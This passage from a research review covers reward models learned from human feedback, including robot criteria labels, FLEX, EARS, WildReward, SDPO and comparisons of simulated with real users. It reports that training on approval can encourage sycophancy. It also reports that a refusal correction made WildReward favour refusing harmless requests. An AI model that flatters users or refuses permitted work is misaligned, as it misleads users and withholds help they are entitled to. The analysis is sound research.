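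| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Separate criteria | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The third row roughly controls for the amount of feedback. In the toast task, annotators gave 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, and the matching baseline used 1,492 overall choices. Separate criteria still did far better, although each percentage is approximate because each method had 20 attempts. Judgements on separate criteria were also about 1.85 times faster to collect per label, because annotators gave several labels each time they viewed a pair.

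Only the toast task was fully "freeform", as people came up with 41 different labels. The researchers chose the criteria in advance for the other three real tasks. The results are good evidence for asking about several criteria separately, but only the toast task tests whether people can supply useful criteria themselves.

Annotators used their own standards in the toast task, but in the other tasks they judged recordings by assigned criteria. After the robot had learned from earlier labels, annotators could compare its new attempts. In the shorts task, they first looked at whether each fold happened at all, and later at wrinkles and alignment. A reward model trained only on the first round would have had little evidence about wrinkles. The success rates measure how well the robot did the tasks and don't show whether it satisfied any particular annotator.

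The method also doesn't learn a user's trade-offs, which a reward function normally contains. It learns which recording is faster and which is more hygienic, but not how much speed a user would give up for hygiene, so whoever runs the robot has to set the target scores. This helps when no recording shows the desired combination. In a simulated task, all the demonstrations of placing a nut on the right-hand peg were slow, while some on the left-hand peg were fast. Asked for both "right" and "fast", the robot took 253 steps on average, compared with about 390 for robots trained on overall preferences. But a household robot would still need to learn the trade-offs from its user.

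### Corrections that change the list of features

A robot with a linear reward over a short list of features can learn trade-offs from demonstrations if the list includes the right features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses corrections to edit the list and demonstrations to set the weights.

Suppose a robot carrying coffee tracks its distance from a wooden bowl, and the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes up to three edits, in this order:

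1. A language model checks whether the current features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new one, here the distance from the laptop, and writes code to calculate it.
2. It guesses the broader intent and widens the feature to match, so that the robot also avoids phones and other electronics.
3. It goes through the list and removes features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance from the bowl.

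The robot then fits new weights to the demonstrations. The edits have to happen in this order because the second can widen a feature that the first just added, and the third should be based on the features in their final form.

In a simple grid world, the researchers tested FLEX on seven combinations of missing, narrow and irrelevant features. Scores run from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. When all three problems occurred together, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, one that started with a long list and removed features scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored 0.78. In longer simulated tasks with five corrections in a row, the other methods got worse as the corrections added up, partly because they accumulated irrelevant features.

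Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm by typing. Each tried three methods, one in each of three tasks, and gave five corrections per task. Participants worked from assigned preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The robot's reward changed after each correction, so the next movement they saw reflected everything they had said so far, which makes this study one of the better tests of repeated feedback. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives at understanding their intent. They also rated its task performance higher than that of the method that only adds features. Differences in ease of use were not significant.

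The screen showed participants the goal path next to the robot's current one, so they only had to describe a visible difference. A user at home has to notice what is wrong without seeing the goal path. The researchers later ran the method on a physical arm, using the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations, but nobody corrected the arm in a continuing exchange.

The tasks also suit the second edit because common sense leads to the assigned preference every time. Coffee damages electronics, candles ignite paper, and bowling balls break glasses. Someone who worries about the laptop only because it holds an unfinished thesis may not mind a cup passing over an old calculator. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also ignores the strength of a preference,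 since it uses remarks only to decide which features matter. "Stay even further away from the laptop" should raise a weight. QuickLAP could use that remark to change the weight, but only if distance from the laptop were already on its list of features.

### Rewards from one written specification

A language model can also write the reward function from a description before the robot acts. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* for instructions about the order of subtasks. In one simulated kitchen, an agent moving apples and eggs to a sink should alternate between the two, and avoid a stool while fetching or delivering an egg.

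A reward that depends only on the current situation and action can't express the first rule if the description of the situation omits what the agent delivered last, which is another missing feature. Qian and colleagues have GPT-4o write one reward function that scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and another that scores each movement within a subtask. Among agents that finished the kitchen task, 62.5% of those with the two-part reward followed both instructions perfectly, compared with none of those with an ordinary reward.

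Thirty people recruited online then watched videos of agents in two other simulated tasks and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched written instructions. For an instruction to chop vegetables in a particular order, agents using the two-part reward averaged 4.47 and those using the ordinary one averaged 1.70. The participants judged the agents against assigned instructions, not their own preferences, and gave no feedback for the agents to learn from. The study therefore shows that people could recognise when an agent had followed a clear instruction, which is easier than finding out what they want.

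Even a very detailed description can produce a poor reward function. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), a language model produced a reward function for giving insulin to patients, using a description written by another model that had seen the true reward's code. The resulting ranking of simulated treatment courses had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

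Their system, EARS, reached 0.84 from the same description by turning it into comparisons. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and one a facilitator, first agree on a few features. The program then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two of these features, without running the simulator. A language model picks the outcome in each pair that better matches the description, and the program fits the weights to these choices. As in LILO, which also translates remarks into comparisons, the model judges one trade-off at a time instead of writing a whole formula.

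With a less detailed description, meant to resemble what a careful person might write, EARS scored 0.85 on the same reward and direct prompting scored 0.27. But EARS did worse than direct prompting on one of the traffic-control rewards. A language model wrote the "realistic" descriptions by filling in a template using a summary of the true reward. No person wrote a description or compared the invented outcomes.

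The scores therefore show how well EARS recovers a reward function from a description written by someone who already knows it. A person who had never watched the system run might leave out something important, as GATE's participants did when they wrote about their own preferences. If they could give only one specification, they couldn't add it later. Participants in the FLEX study, however, could correct the next movement when a new object showed that something was missing.

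## Reward models trained on conversations with deployed assistants

People who use an assistant for their own purposes also correct it, without an experimenter asking them to. Unlike the participants in the games and robot studies, these users have no assigned preference and mostly aren't trying to teach. Their conversational feedback is the approval, complaint or correction in the message that follows an answer. Chat logs contain many such corrections. The most studied public collection is WildChat, which gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations.

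### From a complaint to a number

Suppose a user asks for a short email to a travel agent about nonstop flights to Denver. The assistant writes four paragraphs, and the user replies "Too long. I asked for a short email." Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, have a language model read such exchanges and sort the reply into one of five categories:

| Category | Example of a reply | Training label |
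|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's not what I need" | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++" | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question" | None |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it" | 4 |

The complaint about the email points out a missed instruction, so its label is 2. The reward model then receives the conversation, the request and the four-paragraph email, and learns to predict the label. Its input excludes the complaint because, in use, the model has to score answers before anyone replies to them.

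The training objective, called ordinal regression, splits the label y into three yes-or-no questions: whether it is above 1, above 2 and above 3. For a label of 2 the right answers are yes, no and no, so training minimises

−log P(y > 1) − log(1 − P(y > 2)) − log(1 − P(y > 3))

and the reward is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the model starts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for the long email, the reward is 2.6 and the loss is 1.13. The second question contributes 0.92 of that loss, so training on this example mainly lowers the second probability. If that probability falls to 0.2, the reward drops to 2.2.

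This objective can train a reward model on a single answer to each request, whereas the Bradley–Terry model needs two answers to the same request, which logs rarely contain. The objective also doesn't assume that the labels are evenly spaced, although the final reward counts each step from one label to the next as one point.

### How WildReward was built

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Hand-written rules keep only English and Chinese conversations and drop requests that need images, web searches or an outside document. They also drop very short messages and conversations with histories of more than 20 turns.
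2. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b sorts each follow-up into the five categories, with instructions to choose neutral unless the evidence is strong.
3. A program looks for neutral follow-ups within two turns of a positive one and on a similar topic, and relabels them as positive.
4. The language model checks whether any complaints are about a refusal that was justified.
5. The program discards the remaining neutral cases, which leaves about 186,000 labelled answers.

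Peng and colleagues first tried a simpler three-way classification on 10,000 follow-ups. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In the shapes game, by comparison, teachers gave praise or criticism in 63% of episodes.

The finished dataset has a much higher share of positive labels than the sample. The third step added about 12,310 positive examples, which enlarged the positive group by 29% and implies a total of roughly 55,000. That is three positive labels for every seven negative ones, compared with one for every 17 in the sample. The broader "positive engagement" category probably accounts for much of the difference, but an instruction in the labelling prompt may too. It lets the language model judge the answer itself when the user's message is unclear, marking a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. These labels reflect the language model's opinion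 rather than the user's, and it is unclear how many there are.

### Complaints about justified refusals

Someone who asks for help with a crime may complain when the assistant refuses. If the complaint counts against the answer, the reward model learns to give refusals low scores. The fourth step corrected only 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the dataset, but the corrections had a large effect. The table shows how often the smaller version of WildReward, with 4 billion parameters, preferred the right response in a safety test.

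| Training data | Refuse a harmful request | Answer a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 90% | 72% |
| Without the refusal check | 29% | 97% |
| Without the relabelled neutral cases | 68% | 78% |
| Without either | 40% | 96% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the first column. The second shows that the corrected model wrongly preferred a refusal for 28% of harmless requests, up from 3%. The average of the two columns still rose from 63% to 81%. The correction seems to have helped the model tell the two kinds of request apart, but also to have made it favour refusals generally.

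### Results against annotated comparisons

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models, most of them trained on large sets of annotated comparisons. A higher score in the table means the model picked the better answer more often.

| Test | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
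| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward led on the two tests where factual accuracy counts more than attractive style. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because users complain about answers that are long and wrong. But WildReward was behind on the test of human preference, which is a little odd for a model trained on people's reactions.

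WildReward's results may instead come from its base model, Qwen3, which is newer than the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and InternLM2 models that the other eight started from. Training the same Qwen3 model on annotated comparisons would separate the two explanations. Having gpt-oss-120b label the answers without reading the follow-ups would show how much the users contributed. Without these controls, the table is good evidence that logs can produce a competitive reward model, but weak evidence that logs are better than annotations.

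Models trained on the same number of examples did consistently better when the examples came from ten times as many users, which is more direct evidence that the users matter. More users also bring more varied requests, so the improvement may not be entirely due to their feedback.

WildReward was also useful for training an assistant. Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight answers to each request and was trained to prefer the one WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, one of the eight other reward models, scored the answers. The average reached only 58.6 when the answers came from a fixed set written before training.

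### Why the same feedback can look noisy

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They found that feedback was frequent but hard to learn from.

Even its frequency depends on the definition. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified WildChat messages in a third way, and the estimates are far apart:

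| Study | What counts as feedback | Share of WildChat follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Clear approval or criticism | 18% |
| Jin and colleagues | Praise, or another attempt that adds information | 38% |
| Liu and colleagues | Also rephrasing and asking for missing details | About 92% |

The last figure is based on only 34 conversations, many of them long. Still, most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of negative feedback. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label the y-axis?" as negative feedback because the first plot fell short, but a strict labeller could call it an ordinary next request.

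The broader definition is also harder to apply. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback the human annotators had marked, and 61% of what it flagged was correct. Peng and colleagues found few errors among their positive and negative labels, but they used a newer model and looked only for clear cases.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each WildChat request twice, once from the request alone and once when also given the original answer and the user's complaint. A reward model given only the request preferred the informed answer 9% of the time, which is not surprising, since an answer tailored to a complaint can look odd without it. But when the reward model was also given the complaint, it preferred the informed answer only 44% of the time.

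Finally, they trained two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on these answers. MT-Bench has short questions written by people for the test, and WildBench has longer, more detailed ones from real users. The table gives the results for WildChat data.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
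| Original answers, encouraged if praised and discouraged if criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Reading users' complaints produced the best training data for short questions but much worse data for detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this data trained the models to guess what users wanted but hadn't said, which is unhelpful when the instructions are already complete.

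These results don't contradict WildReward, because the two projects use feedback differently. WildReward keeps only how satisfied the user was and averages over 186,000 cases, so one user's odd request has little influence. Liu and colleagues' informed answers put one user's wishes into an answer meant for everyone. The method in the second row of the table is closest to WildReward because it also uses only approval and disapproval, but it trains directly on the original answers, many of them from weak models. A reward model can apply what it learned to better answers. WildReward also discards unclear follow-ups.

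Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that some of the noise comes from the evaluation. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, then had two models revise the answers with and without a user-style correction. They repeated the test on 1,000 pieces of real feedback and measured how often the revision fixed the problem.

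| Model | Planted errors, no feedback | Planted errors, feedback | Real feedback withheld | Real feedback given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 26% | 53% |

When only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a stronger language model comparing the two revisions should always have preferred that one. On the real data, it did so in only 34% of these cases for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. Otherwise, it preferred the other revision or declared a tie. A judge like this would underrate feedback in an experiment such as Liu and colleagues'.

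The results for planted errors are reliable because human annotators largely agreed with the automatic check of whether a revision had worked. On the real data, agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The check also measures whether the revision did what the user said, which favours a model that has read the user's complaint. The experiment therefore shows that a model can infer a good deal about what a user wanted from that user's complaint, but it doesn't show whether the change would suit other users.

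### Learning without a reward model

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the label and the reward. Their method, SDPO, uses the fact that a language model can usually improve its answer once it has read the user's reply. For each word of the original answer, the program compares two probabilities from the same model:

A = log [P(word | conversation and follow-up) / P(word | conversation)]

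Both also depend on the words already written. In the email example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.30 to the word that opens the second paragraph, and that the probability drops to 0.03 when "Too long" is added to the prompt. A is then log(0.03/0.30), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely the next time someone asks for a short email. The greeting might keep the same probability, in which case its A is 0 and training doesn't change it. Because SDPO calculates A for each word, it can show which part of the email was at fault, whereas WildReward's label of 2 applies to the whole email.

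Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. They then trained Qwen3-8B on a random selection of the same size.

| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
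| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but unfiltered conversations did notably little harm. This may be partly because irrelevant follow-ups barely affect the probabilities. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 times 4, A was close to zero for every word of the email.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also derive a link to the user's reward r. Under assumptions they call idealised, A for a whole answer is on average

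r(request, answer) − log Z(request, answer)

and they conclude that SDPO can be seen as implicitly maximising the reward. But Z depends on the answer, so it can't be ignored. Suppose one answer is worth 5 points more than another whatever the user says next. Then r and log Z both rise by 5, and A is the same for both answers.

The derivation also assumes that the model treats the follow-up as evidence about which answer came before it. Long emails are the most likely to provoke "Too long", so under this assumption, reading the complaint should make long emails more probable. SDPO avoids this by prompting the model to use the message as guidance. The benchmark results are therefore a better reason to trust the method than the derivation is.

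Feedback-conditional training, from Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, deliberately treats feedback as evidence about the answer. The model learns to produce the answers that would have earned a given comment:

P(answer | request, comment) ∝ P(answer | request) × P(comment | request, answer)

During training, each comment goes in front of the request that led to it, and the model learns to reproduce the answer. Once trained, the model gets a favourable comment in the same position, such as "Accurate and clear", and writes an answer to match. Poor answers are useful because the model learns which answers draw criticism. On a set of maths problems, a model trained this way scored 68.5% after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a very negative one.

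In a second training stage, the model generates answers with favourable comments in its prompt and receives new feedback on them. This brought its average on five maths benchmarks to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for a standard method that used numerical scores from the same source. Luo and colleagues argue that a single number loses information, since "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" could both score 0.8. Their procedure still used numerical scores to select favourable comments and known answers to select the first training examples.

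GPT-5-nano wrote all the feedback, so no users took part. In a smaller version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8% when GPT-5-nano imitated casual users instead of professional reviewers. Comments about conciseness made training unstable because they rewarded short answers for being short, which made the next answers even shorter.

Both methods avoid a fixed satisfaction scale and can use details that such a scale would lose. But neither scores new answers, so they can't be used to measure held-out accuracy or rank a list of flights. Peng and colleagues could trace the effect of 572 mislabelled refusals by testing the reward model before they trained an assistant with it. With SDPO, a similar bias would show up only in the assistant's behaviour. SDPO's word-by-word values are easy to read for a single exchange, but they don't give an overall description of what the user wants.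 Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Who comments, when and about what

All these methods learn from the users who reply, and those users are not a random sample. Suppose an answer satisfies 900 of 1,000 users, but only 2% of them say so, while 30% of the dissatisfied users complain. The log then contains 18 pieces of praise and 30 complaints, so the answer appears to have satisfied only about 38% of users.

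Labels drawn from follow-up messages overrepresent users who struggle, because a user who corrects the assistant ten times contributes ten labels and one who gets a good answer immediately contributes none. Jin and colleagues found that 27% of user messages in multi-turn WildChat conversations were opening requests. Since each conversation has one opening request and one final answer, about 27% of the answers had no follow-up. Some of those users left satisfied and others gave up. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were further attempts with feedback.

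Users can only object to faults they notice, such as a missing table or code that won't run, so a confidently stated error may pass without comment. Selective praise is more worrying. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these requests came from people who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised it for going along. Training on approval can also encourage sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

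Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction for a related problem. Their signals are actions such as copying an answer. In their model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also in the habit of copying that kind of answer. An answer that nobody copied may therefore be a good one. If y is the probability that the user likes it and t is the probability that they would copy it if they did, then

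P(liked | not copied) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Suppose users like 70% of both factual and casual answers. They copy 80% of the factual answers they like, 5% of the casual ones they like, and none that they dislike. A simple learner that treats every uncopied answer as a failure would be wrong about 32% of the uncopied factual answers and 69% of the uncopied casual ones.

The method trains one network to estimate y and another to estimate t. It uses the formula to divide each uncopied answer between "liked" and "disliked", then retrains both networks on the result. On three datasets, the predicted preferences explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true ones. Predictions made by treating every uncopied answer as disliked explained 12%, 15% and 55%.

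Wang and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right, but logs alone aren't enough to ensure that they are. If users copy 7% of some kind of answer, they may like 70% and copy a tenth of those, or like 10% and copy seven-tenths of those. Both explanations fit the logs equally well, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a survey of users who didn't copy. The experiments also simulated copying, by hiding most of the positive labels in annotated datasets according to the paper's model of how people copy.

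The same reasoning could apply to written feedback if researchers estimated how often satisfied and dissatisfied users comment. Written feedback also has an advantage over copying as a signal, because some comments are clearly negative, whereas the absence of a copy never is. But none of the methods that learn from follow-ups corrects for how often each group comments, and WildReward drops the unclear cases.

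### One reward for everyone or one for each user

WildReward gives an answer the same score for every user, unless the conversation so far reveals something about them. A pooled reward like this works well for penalising faults that bother everyone, such as code that doesn't run, but less well for matters of taste, where users differ. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. About 50% wanted expansive answers and 36% wanted concise ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow.

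Pooling is also a problem when some users complain more readily than others. Suppose 50 users want expansive answers and complain about a tenth of the answers they dislike, while 36 want concise answers and complain about half. Giving everyone an expansive answer draws 18 complaints, and giving everyone a concise one draws five. The pooled reward would favour concise answers, which most of these users don't want.

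Researchers who want a pooled reward try to remove personal preferences from the data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. They used a language model to select feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it kept only 47.9%. Peng and colleagues tested WildReward on 948 held-out answers, after removing any complaint that at least one of two authors attributed to personal preference. WildReward predicted users' satisfaction much better than the other reward models did, but the test excluded the personal preferences that an assistant would need to learn about an individual.

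Jin and colleagues use a language model to summarise each user's preferences from their past conversations. A reward model then reads the summary, the user's request and a proposed answer, and scores the answer. If a user has often asked for statistics, an answer that includes them should score higher. The researchers generate 64 answers to each request and train the assistant to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest. The resulting assistant beat strong baselines at personalisation, and a study with human judges found the same pattern.

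This is closer to learning one user's reward function, but the reward model is general-purpose and takes a description as input. It isn't fitted to the user's own choices, so it can't learn how much brevity this person would give up for another statistic. It also inherits any mistakes in the summary.

SDPO personalises by continuing to train the assistant on one user's replies. With a simulated user who wanted concise, casual answers for beginners, the trained model beat the original in 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the preference flipped after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed what it had learned, which would be difficult for the Bayesian learners that assume fixed preferences. But Qwen3-8B both simulated this user and judged the answers, and its instructions were to comment only on the stated preferences. Real users mix complaints about style with factual corrections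 and new requests, and often don't reply at all.

A more realistic test would use logs from returning users. Researchers could fit a personal reward to someone's early conversations, then check whether it predicts that person's later complaints better than a pooled reward does.

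## Direct comparisons of simulated and real users

*PRISM-X* tested personalised models on the people whose feedback had trained them. In 2023, 1,500 people rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset, giving about 46 ratings each. In 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, playing each participant. The study shows how well feedback predicts a person's preferences two years later, and whether a simulated user would have given the same answers as the real one.

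### What two-year-old ratings were worth

All four models were versions of Llama 3. One was the generic model, and another had a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the third on everyone's 2023 ratings. They trained the fourth on the same ratings but added a personal component to the model. For each user, this component learns a list of weights on a shared set of building blocks, and the weighted mix is placed before the user's request. The weights play a role similar to that of θ, but the building blocks have no names, so nobody can tell from the weights what the model has learned about a user.

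Participants typed a request, picked the best of four answers, talked with all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated the models. They did this four times, on topics ranging from anything they liked to their emotional wellbeing.

| Model | Picked after the first answer | Final rating compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | |
| User description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
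| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned with a personal component | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Pooled fine-tuning alone gave about three-quarters of the personal model's gain. The remaining 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, were statistically significant, but the two models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first at the end. People may agree about most of what makes a good answer, which would favour pooled rewards like those learned from chat logs. But 46 ratings per person is also little data for learning individual tastes. The prompted model probably did badly because its answers were the shortest and people strongly preferred longer ones. Adding 100 characters to a first answer multiplied its odds of selection by 1.57.

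Changing tastes are a less likely reason for the small personal gain. 92% of participants agreed that the description of a good assistant they had written in 2023 still fit. People easily agree with their own words, and nearly half of the participants edited their descriptions, though most edits were small.

People also gave flattering answers higher ratings. GPT-5.4 scored the answers for sycophancy from 1 to 10, and those from the fine-tuned models averaged half a point more than the others. Among answers of equal length, specificity and friendliness, each additional point of sycophancy came with a rating 2.25 points higher. Simulated users would not have exposed this bias, because their rankings favoured sycophancy about as much as people's did.

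### Right on average and wrong about individuals

GPT-4o received each participant's demographics, their description of a good assistant and a statement of their values. It ranked the models after reading the participant's four conversations in one condition, and after holding its own conversations in the other. The task is close to reward inference because the simulator has to work out from a person's self-description which answers they would prefer.

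The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Four models make six pairs, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the top two, five of the six pairs agree, so τ is 0.67.

| Ranking compared with the participant's | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
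|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

I have to be careful with the last row.

The ceiling compares two answers that a participant gave moments apart about the same conversations, so it is fair only for the simulator that read those conversations. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it talked about different things, so even a perfect copy of the participant might have ranked the models differently.

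The researchers also estimated each model's overall popularity, however, and the estimates from human and simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. But a correlation over four models is a lenient test. The version that read human conversations scored 0.99 even though it ranked the pooled model above the personal one.

A simulator can match the average preferences of real users even if it has no information about individuals. Suppose 60 of 100 travellers prefer nonstop flights and 40 prefer cheap ones. A simulator that assigns these preferences at random in the same proportions gets the average right, but it assigns the right preference to only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of the travellers. It could be useful to an airline planning its routes, but not to an assistant booking for one traveller.

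Some errors also cancel out in the average. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last only 7% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the order, so every model benefited equally and the bias barely affected the popularity estimates, but each individual ranking still partly reflected the list order. People had only a slight bias, towards the last position.

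*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much of the error in simulated survey answers cancels when two countries are compared. Six simulators, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, answered 60 questions as residents of 12 countries. If the simulators overstate support for a policy by 15 points in both France and Japan, for example, the estimated difference between the countries is still right. About 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six simulators, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country. But the average error fell only from 20 points for single countries to 17 for differences between countries, because a difference also combines the remaining errors of both countries.

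Comparing two reward learners on the same simulator can correctly measure the difference between them even if both scores are inflated, but only if the simulator's quirks help both learners equally.

### Learning a writing style from edits

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested preference-learning programs with both human and simulated users. Their study is the most direct test of whether reward-inference results from simulated users carry over to real ones, though the programs learned from users' edits rather than their remarks. A program summarised an article, the user revised the summary to suit an assigned audience, such as children watching television, and the program tried to make the next summary need less editing. One version used the user's last five edits as examples, another kept a written list of inferred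 preferences and updated it after each edit, and a baseline version did no learning.

With GPT-4o as the user, both learning programs beat the baseline after a single edit, then stopped improving. With 30 people, who each edited ten summaries, the program given examples did no better at the end than at the start. The program given the written list did improve, but only eight people used it, and they mostly deleted sentences without rewriting anything. Gröner and Chiou suspect fatigue, since a tired user who makes fewer changes looks the same as a satisfied one by this measure.

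Each group had only 8 to 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Gröner and Chiou also excluded 16 participants who left the first summary unchanged, some of whom may have liked it, although looser exclusions gave similar results. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programs fail with people, but a good reason not to assume that the simulated result holds for real users.

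For the child audience, GPT-4o's revised summaries averaged 157 tokens (roughly, word pieces), while people's averaged 88. The program with the written list recorded that one person had "shortened the summary significantly" but not how long the result was, so later summaries stayed long. It had learned the direction of the preference but not its strength, which users' verbal descriptions also tend to leave out.

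### How simulated users make the task easier

A simulated user can also change what evidence the assistant gets. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The assistant was always GPT-5.2. Their User-Sim Index summarises how closely a simulator resembles people, from 0 to 100. For most behaviours, it compares the simulator's rate with the human rate:

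100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7. The index averages six parts, of which four cover behaviour, one compares how often the assistant succeeds, and one compares ratings in a survey after the conversation.

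| User | Released | Index | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 92.7 | 87 | 98 | 88 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 76.0 | 45 | 87 | 75 | 88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 73.5 | 47 | 77 | 73 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 71.2 | 32 | 84 | 75 | 72 |
| UserLM-8B | 2025 | 62.0 | 31 | 51 | 57 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 61.7 | 44 | 67 | 49 | 45 |
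| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 59.2 | 33 | 72 | 47 | 45 |

The human score comes from comparing three groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators, and newer or more capable models were not reliably better. Style accounts for 7 of the 17 points between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, but it includes habits such as using dashes, which hardly affect what a learner can infer. The timing and amount of information matter more for reward inference but account for only about 2 points of the gap. The index also compares averages, so a simulator could score well by behaving like the same average customer in every conversation.

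One task shows how early disclosure helps the assistant. A customer returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when asked, got an error, and was unsure which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered the same questions in full sentences, volunteered that it had no order number, and confirmed the item, order and refund method in one message. It finished in three turns, compared with the person's eight. In an airline task, the assistant opened the wrong booking. The person repeated that the booking was wrong, but GPT-4o apologised and asked for three bags on a booking that didn't match the trip. An assistant talking to that simulator gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

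The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Part of this difference is probably because conversations with simulators are easier, but some of it may come from the scoring. An automatic check compares the final database with one expected result, so a simulator that follows its script exactly will pass more often than a person who settles for a reasonable alternative. People considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that failed this check.

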